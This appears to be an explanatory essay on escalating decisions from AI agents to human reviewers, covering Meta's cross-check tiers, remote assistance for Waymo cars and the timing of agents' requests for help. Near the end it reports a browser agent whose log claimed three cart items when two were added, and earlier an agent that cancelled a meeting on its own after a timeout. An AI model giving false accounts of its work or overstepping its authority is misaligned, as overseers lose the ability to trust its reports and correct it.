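Ide and Talamàs model firms that can rent AI systems that all know the same amount. They assume that computing power is plentiful, so human time is the bottleneck. If the AI systems know about as much as the people who did routine work before AI, some of those people move up to answer questions, and the most knowledgeable specialists switch to helping the AI systems. People who stay in routine work get less knowledgeable helpers than before and solve fewer problems. If the AI systems know as much as the people who were specialists before AI, some specialists move down to routine work instead.

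They also consider AI systems that can only give advice. These systems help the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than when AI systems can also do the work.

In a referral system, AI workers pass the cases they cannot solve to a human specialist. Suppose 500 AI workers each solve 98% of their cases, and the specialist could solve 99%. In the time each worker takes to handle one case, she receives ten questions and can answer five. Working alone, she would have finished at most one case in that time, so her slight advantage in knowledge becomes valuable when she applies it to the exceptions of 500 workers. But she spends half her time on questions she cannot answer.

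In *The Turing Valley*, a later paper on those wasted questions, Ide and Talamàs (2024) suppose that machines are better than people at one dimension of a problem and worse at another. Machines try each problem first and refer the ones they fail to a human, who cannot solve some of them either. A better machine has two opposite effects on the human's work. It takes over some problems that she could have solved, and it spares her some that would only have wasted her time.

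Suppose an automated system fails on 20 cases in 1,000 and refers them to a reviewer, who can solve ten. If a better system solves five of the cases she cannot solve and two that she can, 13 referrals remain. She can solve eight of those, so her success rate rises from 50% to 62%. If the better system instead solves two of the cases she cannot solve and five that she can, her success rate falls to 38%. The number of referrals is the same either way, so a company cannot use it to measure how useful its reviewers are.

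This result depends on the reviewer having to solve each problem by herself. If she can fully combine her knowledge with the machine's, she can already solve the supposedly hopeless cases that a better machine could take over, so improving the machine only takes useful work away from her. A referral can also be hopeless because the reviewer lacks the authority to decide it, like the night-shift clerk who cannot waive the quote rule, and a better agent doesn't give her that authority.

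### How a post moves up

Content moderation needs tiers because of its volume. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) reports that 40,000 people were then working on safety and security. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, which describes the company's system as it worked in 2021 and 2022, reports about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. If all 40,000 people had only reviewed posts, each would have had 2,500 a day, or about one every 12 seconds over an eight-hour day, so software has to make most of these decisions.

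Suppose a user condemns a group of men by posting a video of them harassing a woman. If software or a first-line reviewer decides that the video breaks the written rules, Meta normally removes it or puts a warning screen over it. For most users, that decision is final unless they appeal.

Meta puts some posts through a longer review called cross-check, which it built to prevent wrongful removals. The post stays up during this review. A regional team that knows the language and the country reviews it first. If that team also finds a violation, the post goes to what Meta called the Early Response Team, which knows the policies better but relies on the regional team for translation and local context. Hard cases then go to a joint review by policy experts and staff from the public policy, communications and legal teams, and a few reach the company's global leadership. A post can go through five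 reviews, including the first decision, before Meta acts against it.

The process stops as soon as any reviewer finds no violation, so each additional tier gives a violating post another chance to stay up. If each reviewer wrongly clears one violating post in ten, independently of the others, 19% of violating posts will stay up after two further reviews and 34% after four. Reviewers in the upper tiers are more expert, which should reduce these figures. But this process can correct only wrongful removals, and the added reviews that correct them also leave more violating posts up.

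### Rules that only specialists may apply

The "spirit of the policy" allowance from the child-marriage case is one of several *escalation-only* rules at Meta, which first-line reviewers may not apply. Others protect newsworthy posts or require context to apply. For example, only a specialist team may decide whether a post contains a violent threat against police officers. A first-line reviewer may understand that a video condemns harassment but have no power to act on that understanding.

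According to the Oversight Board, about 0.01% of the content that Meta identified for enforcement reached a reviewer who could apply these rules through cross-check. That is roughly 10,000 posts a day if the base is the 100 million daily enforcement attempts. The Board points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. At that rate, these reviewers could correct at most 1% of the mistakes, even if every post they reviewed was one. The real limit is somewhat higher because posts can also reach them in other ways.

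Meta's escalation rate of 0.01% mainly reflects how few cases get through to the specialists, whereas in Garicano's model it would mean that the first tier solves 99.99% of its cases.

Meta keeps discretion away from the first tier for the sake of consistency. According to an Oversight Board decision about a post that two reviewers had wrongly removed despite an allowance for reporting, Meta prefers reviewers not to infer a user's intent because avoiding such inferences reduces subjectivity and bias and lets the rules work at scale. If the intent is unclear, the default is to remove the post. The worry is reasonable, since thousands of people judging intent for themselves will disagree. But Meta could not say why the two reviewers had made their mistake, and it did not require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the content. Without reasons, it is hard to tell whether a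 reviewer misread the post, did not know about the allowance or thought that someone else should apply it.

Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. In another case, all of the roughly 40 reviewers judged that a post broke no rule, but Meta later considered removal the correct decision. Their instructions were to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta should improve both these instructions and the paths for escalation. Another reviewer with the same instructions would probably have made no difference. Somebody had to recognise that the case belonged in a higher tier, which is difficult for reviewers who are told to ignore intent when intent is what makes the case unusual.

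First-tier reviewers sometimes do not know that an exception exists. Facebook had internal guidance that let users discuss the prison conditions of people it had designated as dangerous, but it lost this guidance for three years. According to the Oversight Board, Facebook learned of the error only because a user appealed a removal to the Board. Facebook had also not made the exception public, so other users could hardly complain that it was being ignored.

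The harassment example comes from the Oversight Board's *India sexual harassment video* (2023), which concerns a post that Meta removed and then restored with a warning screen. The specialists learned of the removal because a Meta employee happened to see the post on Instagram. The Board recommended a formal exception, applied only by Meta's internal teams, for posts that raise awareness of such abuse without identifying the victim, showing nudity or sensationalising the assault. It also asked Meta to tell first-line reviewers when to escalate such posts. Without that guidance, whether a post reached the internal teams would still depend on chance.

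Meta adopted an exception of this kind. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria in the three months from December 2024, or about 165 a day. Some would have stayed up anyway, but the report says Meta would previously have removed others. So an escalation-only rule can work for thousands of posts. The number also gives a rough idea of how many similar posts Meta may have removed while the specialists waited for an employee to come across one.

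The new exception, which covers non-consensual touching, also had gaps. In August 2026 the Board ruled on two videos, from India and Brazil, about sexual harassment on public transport. The Oversight Board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) overturned Meta's decisions in both cases and asked for wider exceptions and clearer guidance to reviewers. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*, several human reviewers had assessed each video, and the Board encouraged Meta to extend the exception to harassment that does not involve touching. As in the case of the 40 reviewers, having more people at the same level did not make up for a rule that was too narrow.

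### Who gets a second review, and how long it takes

Posts entered Meta's cross-check program in two ways. The first was through a list of accounts, such as those of politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. The Early Response Team had to review posts from these accounts before Meta could remove them. Meta renamed this part of the program Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. The second way, which Meta opened to all users by early 2022, was through an algorithm that ranked likely mistakes by topic, severity of the penalty, probability of an error, expected audience and who had posted.

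The same regional teams reviewed both groups of posts, and they had to finish those from the listed accounts before turning to those the algorithm had selected. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta carried out the original decision.

This was probably a poor use of the reviewers' time. They overturned the first decision in 70% to 80% of the cases the algorithm chose, compared with 30% to 90% for listed accounts, depending on the period. At the lowest rate, reviewing a listed account's post was less than half as likely to prevent a removal as reviewing a post the algorithm had chosen. The Oversight Board infers that many of the posts that timed out broke no rule. The error rate among those posts may be below 70%, because the algorithm put likelier mistakes higher in the queue, but it would have to be far lower for the inference to be wrong.

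The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether decisions in cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones. A high overturn rate does not by itself show greater accuracy, because a reviewer who cleared every famous person's post would overturn every decision to remove one.

For listed accounts, the danger was slow review. Meta aimed for its regional teams to review posts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on the severity of the suspected violation. On average, a final decision took more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the Board that it had never meant to run a permanent backlog and that the waiting posts were probably of low severity.

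The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and a backlog delayed the review. The video was online for more than a day, and people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram, according to an internal Meta review reported by The Guardian. Meta eventually removed it but did not disable his account, which was the normal penalty. Meta says most views come soon after posting, so even a correct decision may change very little if it comes a week later.

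Meta also accepts reports from Trusted Partners, a network of aid groups, human rights researchers and other organisations in 113 countries. They can bring a case to the company's attention without waiting for a first-line reviewer to escalate it. The Oversight Board reports that Meta resolved 69% of these cases within five days in the spring quarter of 2022. Two years later it managed 81%, even though the amount of content had quadrupled. The typical partner got a faster answer, but the number of cases that took longer than five days more than doubled, from 31 for every 100 cases in 2022 to about 76 for the 400 that replaced them.

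### The outside bodies at the top

A user who has exhausted Meta's own procedures can appeal to the Oversight Board, whose decisions on individual posts bind the company. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals, a third more than in the year before, and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Only two of the decisions were expedited, both about violence after the election in Venezuela. In mid-2022, about a third of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board.

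No plausible increase in staff would let the Board decide most appeals, so it chooses cases that reveal a wider problem and recommends changes to the rules, rather than answering the tier below as a specialist would. By its own count, Meta has implemented, made progress on or claimed to already do 74% of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. Published evidence shows full or partial implementation of 107, about a third. The recommendations can still have a large effect on the tiers below, as the 15,000 posts about harassment show, but a person whose post Meta wrongly removed has almost no chance of getting a ruling.

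Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, settles individual disputes between users in the European Union and platforms, outside the courts. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, of which more than half were eligible. The centre received nine times as many eligible cases in the last month of that period as in the first.

When Appeals Centre Europe could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave potentially harmful content up. People are more likely to pursue a dispute if they have a good case, so these figures are not the platforms' overall error rates. But they do show that many poor decisions get through the platforms' internal tiers of review, and that platforms err both in removing content and in leaving it up.

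The Centre often cannot review a case properly because platforms do not send it the content. The share of cases in which they do has stopped rising, and when a user disputes an account suspension, the platform usually cannot or will not provide the content. An outside tier therefore depends on the organisation it is supposed to check. The Oversight Board has also begun to look at suspensions, and Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes the Board's first review of how Meta enforces rules against whole accounts.

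### Are the tiers worth it?

The best argument for a system like cross-check is the number of mistakes it catches. If 70% or more of the posts the algorithm selects turn out to break no rules, removing them immediately would silence people for no reason. The R Street Institute, a policy research organisation, told the Board that such a system is valuable and arguably necessary alongside automated review, though it wanted far more transparency. The Board also accepts the need for a safeguard but objects to who benefits from it.

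People in the United States and Canada made up 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts that went through list-based review. Meta had a dedicated team to make sure government officials were on the list, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. It also told the Oversight Board that preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of violating content, because of the "perception of censorship". The Board concluded that the list-based program served business interests more than the vulnerable speakers Meta cited in its defence.

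I think this criticism is right about the list but does less damage to the case for escalation-only rules. If only a few people can exercise discretion well, somebody has to ration access to them, and rationing by how likely and how harmful a mistake would be is easier to defend than rationing by who can reach an executive. The Board's recommendations point in this direction. It asked Meta to review posts with human rights value in a separate queue from business partners' posts, to hide severe violations while they await review, and to provide enough reviewers for the posts it selects. Providing enough reviewers is the expensive part, but without them the separate queues would mostly change which posts wait.

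### What changes when the first tier is an agent

A company that puts AI agents in the first tier has less reason to deny them discretion for the sake of consistency. Copies of one model with the same instructions should judge intent more uniformly than thousands of people do, but they may also share a blind spot, as the 40 reviewers did. Similarly, firms in Ide and Talamàs's model never put AI in both tiers, because a second copy has no knowledge that the first lacks. Authority remains a reason to reserve some decisions for people.

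Moderators also learn of mistakes through user complaints, a check that agents may lack. A user usually notices when a post disappears and can complain, which is how the lost guidance was discovered. If a purchasing agent wrongly rejects an unusual offer without referring it to a person, the supplier may assume the company was not interested and not appeal.

The biggest difference between moderating posts and overseeing an agent is the effect of waiting for a decision. A post can stay up or come down while reviewers think, and they can reverse either choice later, although they cannot recover the views it lost while down or undo the unwanted views it got while up. An agent may have to wait partway through a task. Suppose it is changing a traveller's booking and has already cancelled the old flight when it finds that no rule covers the new fare. It cannot restore the old booking, and doing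 nothing leaves the traveller without a seat. If the plane leaves in the morning, even the 12 hours that Meta allowed its regional teams for the most severe cases would be too long.

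## Getting an answer in time

The traveller whose old flight is already cancelled needs a decision before morning, while a car on a freeway may need one within seconds. In both cases the agent's wait has several parts:

*waiting time = network time + queueing + orientation + decision + return*

The request waits until a reviewer is free. The reviewer then works out what is going on, decides, and sends an answer back to the agent. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar sequence for cars, based on experts' accounts. The operator receives and checks a notification, connects to the vehicle, and only then assesses the situation. One expert stressed that the business is profitable only if operators do other work between requests, such as monitoring the fleet. A reviewer will therefore often be busy with another task when a request arrives.

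### Network delay

A car at 65 mph travels about 29 metres a second. It travels about 7 metres during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, and about 290 metres if a human takes ten seconds to answer.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for the average and worst-case delay between their vehicles and their remote assistants. Aurora and Tesla gave neither. The table shows what the office reported for the others, with a dash where it gave no figure.

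| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case | Distance at 65 mph during the average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 3–4 m |
| Waymo, US assistants | 150 ms | – | 4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – | 6 m |
| Waymo, overseas assistants | 250 ms | – | 7 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – | 9 m and 2 m |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms | – |

Research cited by the office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, research has not identified a dangerous delay and no federal standard sets a limit, so each company in effect sets its own.

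No person can answer a question within tenths of a second, however good the connection is. The office argues that every millisecond counts because dangerous situations can arise that quickly. If Waymo moved its overseas work to the United States, it would cut the delay by about 100 milliseconds each way, or 6 metres of driving at 65 mph over the round trip, but the car would still travel hundreds of metres while the person was thinking.

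Network delay probably matters more because it makes the reviewer's view of the scene outdated. A pedestrian may have stepped off the kerb since the camera recorded the image. The companies say their cars ignore outdated or dangerous advice, but a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Several companies also said their cars are designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot reach an assistant in time. The office points out this assumes the car can pull over without help.

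### The reviewer's time

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, timed 34 people with engineering training at a prototype workstation. Each participant handled three kinds of routine request from a simulated shuttle bus that had already stopped:

- The bus had mistaken reflections in a puddle for a possible obstacle, and the participant had to clear it to continue.
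- A parked vehicle blocked the lane, and the participant had to plot a path around it through the oncoming lane.
- A road was closed, and the participant had to choose a new route.

On average, participants took six to eight seconds to accept a request and another 29 to 54 seconds to resolve it, depending on the task and on what else they were doing. The total was 36 to 60 seconds, during which a car travelling at 65 mph would cover 1 to 1.8 kilometres. Ten seconds is therefore an optimistic estimate of how long a human takes to answer.

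In some trials participants also had to do a memory test, which stood in for other work. The harder version made them about seven seconds slower than the easier one. Doing the test did not make them significantly slower than doing no test, but the trials without a test always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the delay caused by divided attention.

Clearing the bus to continue took 16 to 18 seconds less than the other two tasks, a difference Schrank and colleagues attribute to the number of steps and the kind of input each task required. So the reviewer spent a good part of the time operating the controls, and a company could reduce that time by having the agent ask yes-or-no questions.

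Experienced operators would probably be faster than these participants, who were new to the workstation. But the participants had rehearsed all three tasks, the requests came one at a time, and the screen suggested what kind of answer to give. An agent that meets a case the rules do not cover may have no suggestion to offer, and a question about the purpose of a rule can take much longer to answer than one about a puddle.

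Time in the queue can grow more than any other part of the delay as the number of agents increases. In the earlier example of 12 reviewers, the average time in the queue rose from just over one minute to 45 minutes during a surge.

### When to stop waiting

Software agents can have short deadlines too. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system that assisted a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user for presentations. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask, and then waited indefinitely for a reply. This sometimes left other people sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for its user to say whether they were coming.

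The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One instance of Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.

Users took an average of five minutes to answer at their desks but an hour on a handheld device. If a still-pending answer is equally likely to arrive in any minute, 63% of answers from a desk would arrive within a five-minute limit, but only 8% of those from a handheld. An agent whose user was away from her desk would nearly always make a decision it had judged it should leave to her.

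Scerri and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model of when to take a decision back. Let *H* be the value of the reviewer's decision, *D* the value of the agent's own decision, and *C*(*t*) the cost of having waited until time *t*. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability density of an answer arriving at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) the chance that none has arrived by time *T*. If the agent waits until *T* and then decides for itself, the expected value is

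*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*)[*H* − *C*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*)[*D* − *C*(*T*)].

The first term covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case where the agent has to decide alone. To see whether waiting slightly longer helps, take the derivative with respect to *T*. With *H* and *D* constant, it is

*V*′(*T*) = *p*(*T*)(*H* − *D*) − *S*(*T*)*C*′(*T*).

Waiting longer pays while this is positive. Dividing by *S*(*T*) turns *p*(*T*) into the chance per minute of an answer, given that none has come yet, so the agent should keep waiting while

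*chance per minute of an answer × gain from a human decision > cost per minute of delay.*

Suppose a human decision is worth 10 points more than the agent's own, and each minute of delay loses 3 points. If answers take two minutes on average, waiting for one loses an average of 6 points, which is less than the 10 gained, so the agent does better to wait. At an average of five minutes the loss is 15 points, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is an average of three minutes and 20 seconds.

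A busier queue can therefore make asking pointless, even though the question matters as much as before and the reviewer's judgement is just as good. When the earlier team of 12 lost one reviewer, its average queueing time rose by almost three minutes, which was enough on its own to move an agent from the first situation to the second.

In this example, the comparison stays the same while the agent waits, so the agent should wait indefinitely if waiting is worthwhile and otherwise not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cases where the chance of an answer stays constant and the harm from waiting does not accelerate. A time limit makes sense only if something changes during the wait.

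The harm done by waiting can change over time. At the food company, an hour's delay in replacing the pump may do little harm at first, but far more once the stock is about to spoil.

An agent can also learn from silence whether the reviewer is likely to answer. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the duty manager is awake and answers in two minutes on average, and a 20% chance that he is asleep and will not answer. At first the chance of an answer is 0.4 per minute, and waiting another minute is worthwhile because the expected gain is 4 and the loss is 3. But each minute of silence makes it more likely that he is asleep. After about two minutes, the chance that he is awake has fallen to 60%, the expected gain equals the loss, and the agent should stop waiting. In an orderly queue, by contrast, an answer becomes more likely as the agent approaches the front, so an agent that considers only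 the next minute may give up just before its turn.

Friday could also allow more time for an answer, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes. Scerri and colleagues show that this helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. If it is very low, the extra time will probably bring no answer, and if it is very high, the answer would have come soon anyway. Postponing also has to be part of a plan. An early version of Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because the rule it had learned did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

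The later version used the model to plan ahead. It ran around the clock for several months and made thousands of decisions about when to ask, which its developers described as consistently sensible. It asked its user less often when a timely answer was unlikely.

The stopping rule has two weaknesses for referral at scale. First, it treats a human decision only as a better one, ignoring whether the agent has the authority to decide. If the agent asks because only the manager may waive the quote rule, a slow reply does not permit the agent to waive it. Scerri and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by letting users forbid particular actions, and the agent obeyed these prohibitions before it considered expected value. For the purchasing agent, *D* would then be the value of the best action it is allowed to take alone, such as asking the supplier to hold the pump.

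Second, the rule accounts only for the consequences to the agent that asks. When many agents share a team of reviewers, each request lengthens the wait for the others, so agents will ask too often even if they all follow the rule. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly, but they leave the problem to future work.

### Stopping safely before asking

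Reducing the loss from each minute of waiting can make waiting worthwhile. If a parked car loses only 0.5 per minute instead of 3, the break-even point in the example rises from three minutes and 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

German law takes this approach. According to Schrank and colleagues, it does not allow a remote supervisor's interventions to be time-critical. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and the supervisor gets involved only when the vehicle sends a request. As of 2023, when Schrank and colleagues wrote, such remote assistance was the only form of remote operation Germany allowed on public roads.

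Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act also applies to a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as when a broken-down truck blocks its lane beside a solid line that cars may not cross. Much like the pump order, this is a case the rules do not cover. The vehicle must stop in a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre, which the human supervisor can then approve. The car obeys the rule until a person with the authority to make an exception has looked at the scene.

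This arrangement does not guarantee how quickly the supervisor will answer. Schrank and colleagues still measured reaction times because slow answers make the service less economical. A slow answer should not make the service unsafe as long as the stopped vehicle is out of harm's way. During the San Francisco blackout, however, cars that stopped to wait for confirmation blocked intersections, and even a brief stop on a freeway can be dangerous.

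### The California freeway restriction

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that two recent incidents contributed to the order. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar construction-zone incidents in May.

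In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with flashing lights zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). This gives crews time to remove debris or clear an accident. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video footage of an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

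Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that the recall covers eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, so the last three incidents happened after the attempted fix. They probably involved the three cars near Burlingame, although Potter dates that incident to 5 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

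It is not clear whether remote assistants had any part in these incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Hogan, Potter, Claims Journal and Paoletto, 2026) does not mention any request for assistance. The cars may never have sent one, or they may have sent one and received a late or mistaken answer.

An earlier recall suggests why a car might not request help. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives two reasons why Waymo's cars might drive at speed through freeway construction zones. They could fail to recognise the zone, or they could give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the first case, the car detects nothing that would trigger a request, so faster reviewers would not help. In the second, it may have detected the zone but rated the alternatives as worse, and a person's advice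 could be useful if it arrived in time.

The car probably could not get an answer in time. At 65 mph, a car that detects the cones 150 metres ahead reaches them in about five seconds. Braking moderately, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 140 metres and almost ten seconds to stop. By then, a reviewer as fast as the participants in the German study would only just have accepted the request. The car would have to wait at least another half minute in a live freeway lane, where drivers behind it do not expect a stopped vehicle. The shoulder may be safer, but it may be closed or needed by emergency vehicles. If the car has already passed the cones, it would be stopping among workers and machinery.

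Another recall shows a similar difficulty with water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads a Waymo car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. Stopping suddenly on such a road risks a collision from behind, but a car that keeps moving slowly while it waits for advice could drive into deep water.

At intersections, however, waiting can be safer. On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had complied with an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A car that an officer has already stopped can usually stay where it is while it requests instructions.

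### Asking ahead of need

If a self-driving car cannot safely stop to ask for help, it needs the answer before it reaches the problem, as in the look-ahead assistance that Daw and colleagues studied. Operators choose or draw a path instead of driving the car, which keeps their answers quick. Having several people judge the same simulated scene makes the answer more reliable.

The car has to request help early enough, though. If an answer takes ten seconds, the car must send the request at least 290 metres ahead, and if it takes 40 seconds, more than a kilometre ahead, which is probably farther than its sensors can see. The simulation also becomes less useful the further ahead it runs, because other drivers have more time to do something unexpected. The car also has to detect that it is approaching something uncertain, and it won't if it fails to recognise a construction zone.

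Construction closures are easier to handle because road crews usually plan them. A reviewer could mark the closed lanes on the company's map the evening before, and every passing car could use that one answer. The crew may start early or close a different lane, so the cars would still have to look for cones. Police traffic breaks have no published schedule, but the company could decide in advance that its cars should never pass a patrol car weaving across the lanes.

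Software agents can also ask in advance. On Friday afternoon the purchasing agent could ask, "If a cold store fails this weekend and only one supplier can deliver, may I order on a single quote?" The manager would have time to consult a colleague, and the pump order would not have to wait for him on Saturday night.

The main drawback is that reviewers answer questions about things that never happen. If the company needs only one in 20 of these answers and each takes six minutes, it uses two hours of reviewer time for each answer it needs. This may still be worthwhile, because a team needs spare reviewers for busy periods and they could answer these questions in quiet ones. But when the manager answers on Friday, he has to guess what will happen on Saturday. If the only available pump turns out to cost ten times the usual price, his permission may no longer apply, and the agent has to recognise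 that.

### Acting provisionally

An agent can also act first and let a person reverse the decision later. Scerri and colleagues mention this as a possible extension of their model. The delay then does much less harm, because work continues while the reviewer decides.

In the earlier example, a human decision is worth 10 more than the agent's own, each minute of delay loses 3, and answers take five minutes on average. Waiting for the answer therefore loses 15, and not asking loses 10. The agent could instead act provisionally while it waits. If it is wrong one time in five, and a wrong action loses 3 for every minute it stands plus 10 to undo, the expected loss is 0.2 × (15 + 10) = 5, the lowest of the three options. If undoing the action loses 40 instead of 10, the expected loss rises to 11, and the agent would do better not to ask.

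The provisional action therefore matters a great deal. When the five minutes ran out, Friday could have postponed the research meeting instead of cancelling it. The group would have lost a little time but could still have met. In the traffic break, a car could have slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, as Hogan did the first time he encountered a traffic break, even though he did not know what it was. If staying behind turns out to be unnecessary, the car loses a few minutes, whereas passing the police may put it among people who think the road is empty.

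An agent can often keep an action reversible by changing the order of its steps. The agent that was rebooking a flight could have reserved a refundable seat on the new flight, asked about the fare, and cancelled the old booking only after it got an answer.

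## What gets lost between the agent and the reviewer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a request for help to a remote assistant, who gave a wrong answer while the car was still safely stopped. The car then drove past the bus.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus that had stopped on an undivided five-lane street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent a human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"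 Another car passed on the Waymo's side before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

The account omits why the assistant answered "No", what the assistant saw, and how long the answer took. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether the images were outdated. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, because the Waymo assistants who need only a foreign licence work overseas. A network delay of a fraction of a second is also a poor explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question.

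The sequence strongly suggests that the answer made the car move, but this isn't certain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because their software wrongly classified them as being in its way. Waymo updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025. But most of the recorded violations came after that fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why.

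Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest, and warned against guessing at the causes before then.

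### Why the car did not reject the answer

All seven companies in the senator's inquiry said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora (2026) wrote that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo wrote that its cars reject unsafe paths and that the company checks this before every software release.

A vehicle can keep this promise when it can check the advice itself. If an assistant draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, however, the assistant answered a question of fact that the car needed help to settle. Once the car accepted the "No", the rule about school buses no longer applied, and there may have been nothing in the lane ahead to make it stop.

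The car could still have weighed the answer against its own evidence. Suppose that evidence gives a 95% probability, or odds of 19 to 1, that it is looking at a school bus with active signals, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. An assistant is then 49 times as likely to answer "No" when there is no such bus as when there is one, so a "No" lowers the odds to 19 to 49. That leaves a 28% probability that the bus is loading children, which is far too high for the car to proceed. A second "No" from another assistant would lower the probability to below 1%, but only if the two make mistakes independently, which they probably don't when both are looking at the same poor image.

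### Four kinds of loss

Some facts never reach the reviewer. Waymo gives its assistants live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car detects. The Austin assistant may therefore have had the right image available and not looked at it long enough. The 3D picture shows only what the car has detected, so if the car misses a flashing light, the picture probably leaves it out too. The video does not depend on what the car detects.

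An agent also can't pass on information it never collected. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. Asked to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, the agent often failed to scroll through the appetiser section, although the heading was on the screen. Even a complete log of its actions would not mention the recipes it had missed.

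Other facts are true when the agent sends them but out of date when the reviewer reads them. Network delay is usually well under a second, but a package can wait in the queue for many minutes, during which a supplier's offer may expire. A car keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and Zoox told the senator that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. A purchasing agent, by contrast, has to deliberately recheck the facts, both when the manager opens the package and before it places the order.

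The agent's history also has to be shortened for the reviewer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 records of agents working on websites. The agents took about 12 steps per task, but a person needed to see only about three of them to check the result. Leaving out most of the history is therefore sensible, provided the right parts remain. The paper's software for selecting the important pages found 86% of them. At that rate, if the misses are independent, a reviewer checking a task with two important pages would be missing at least one about a quarter of the time.

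A summary can also be false. One participant in the browser study read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained two, and ended up with a wrong pizza order.

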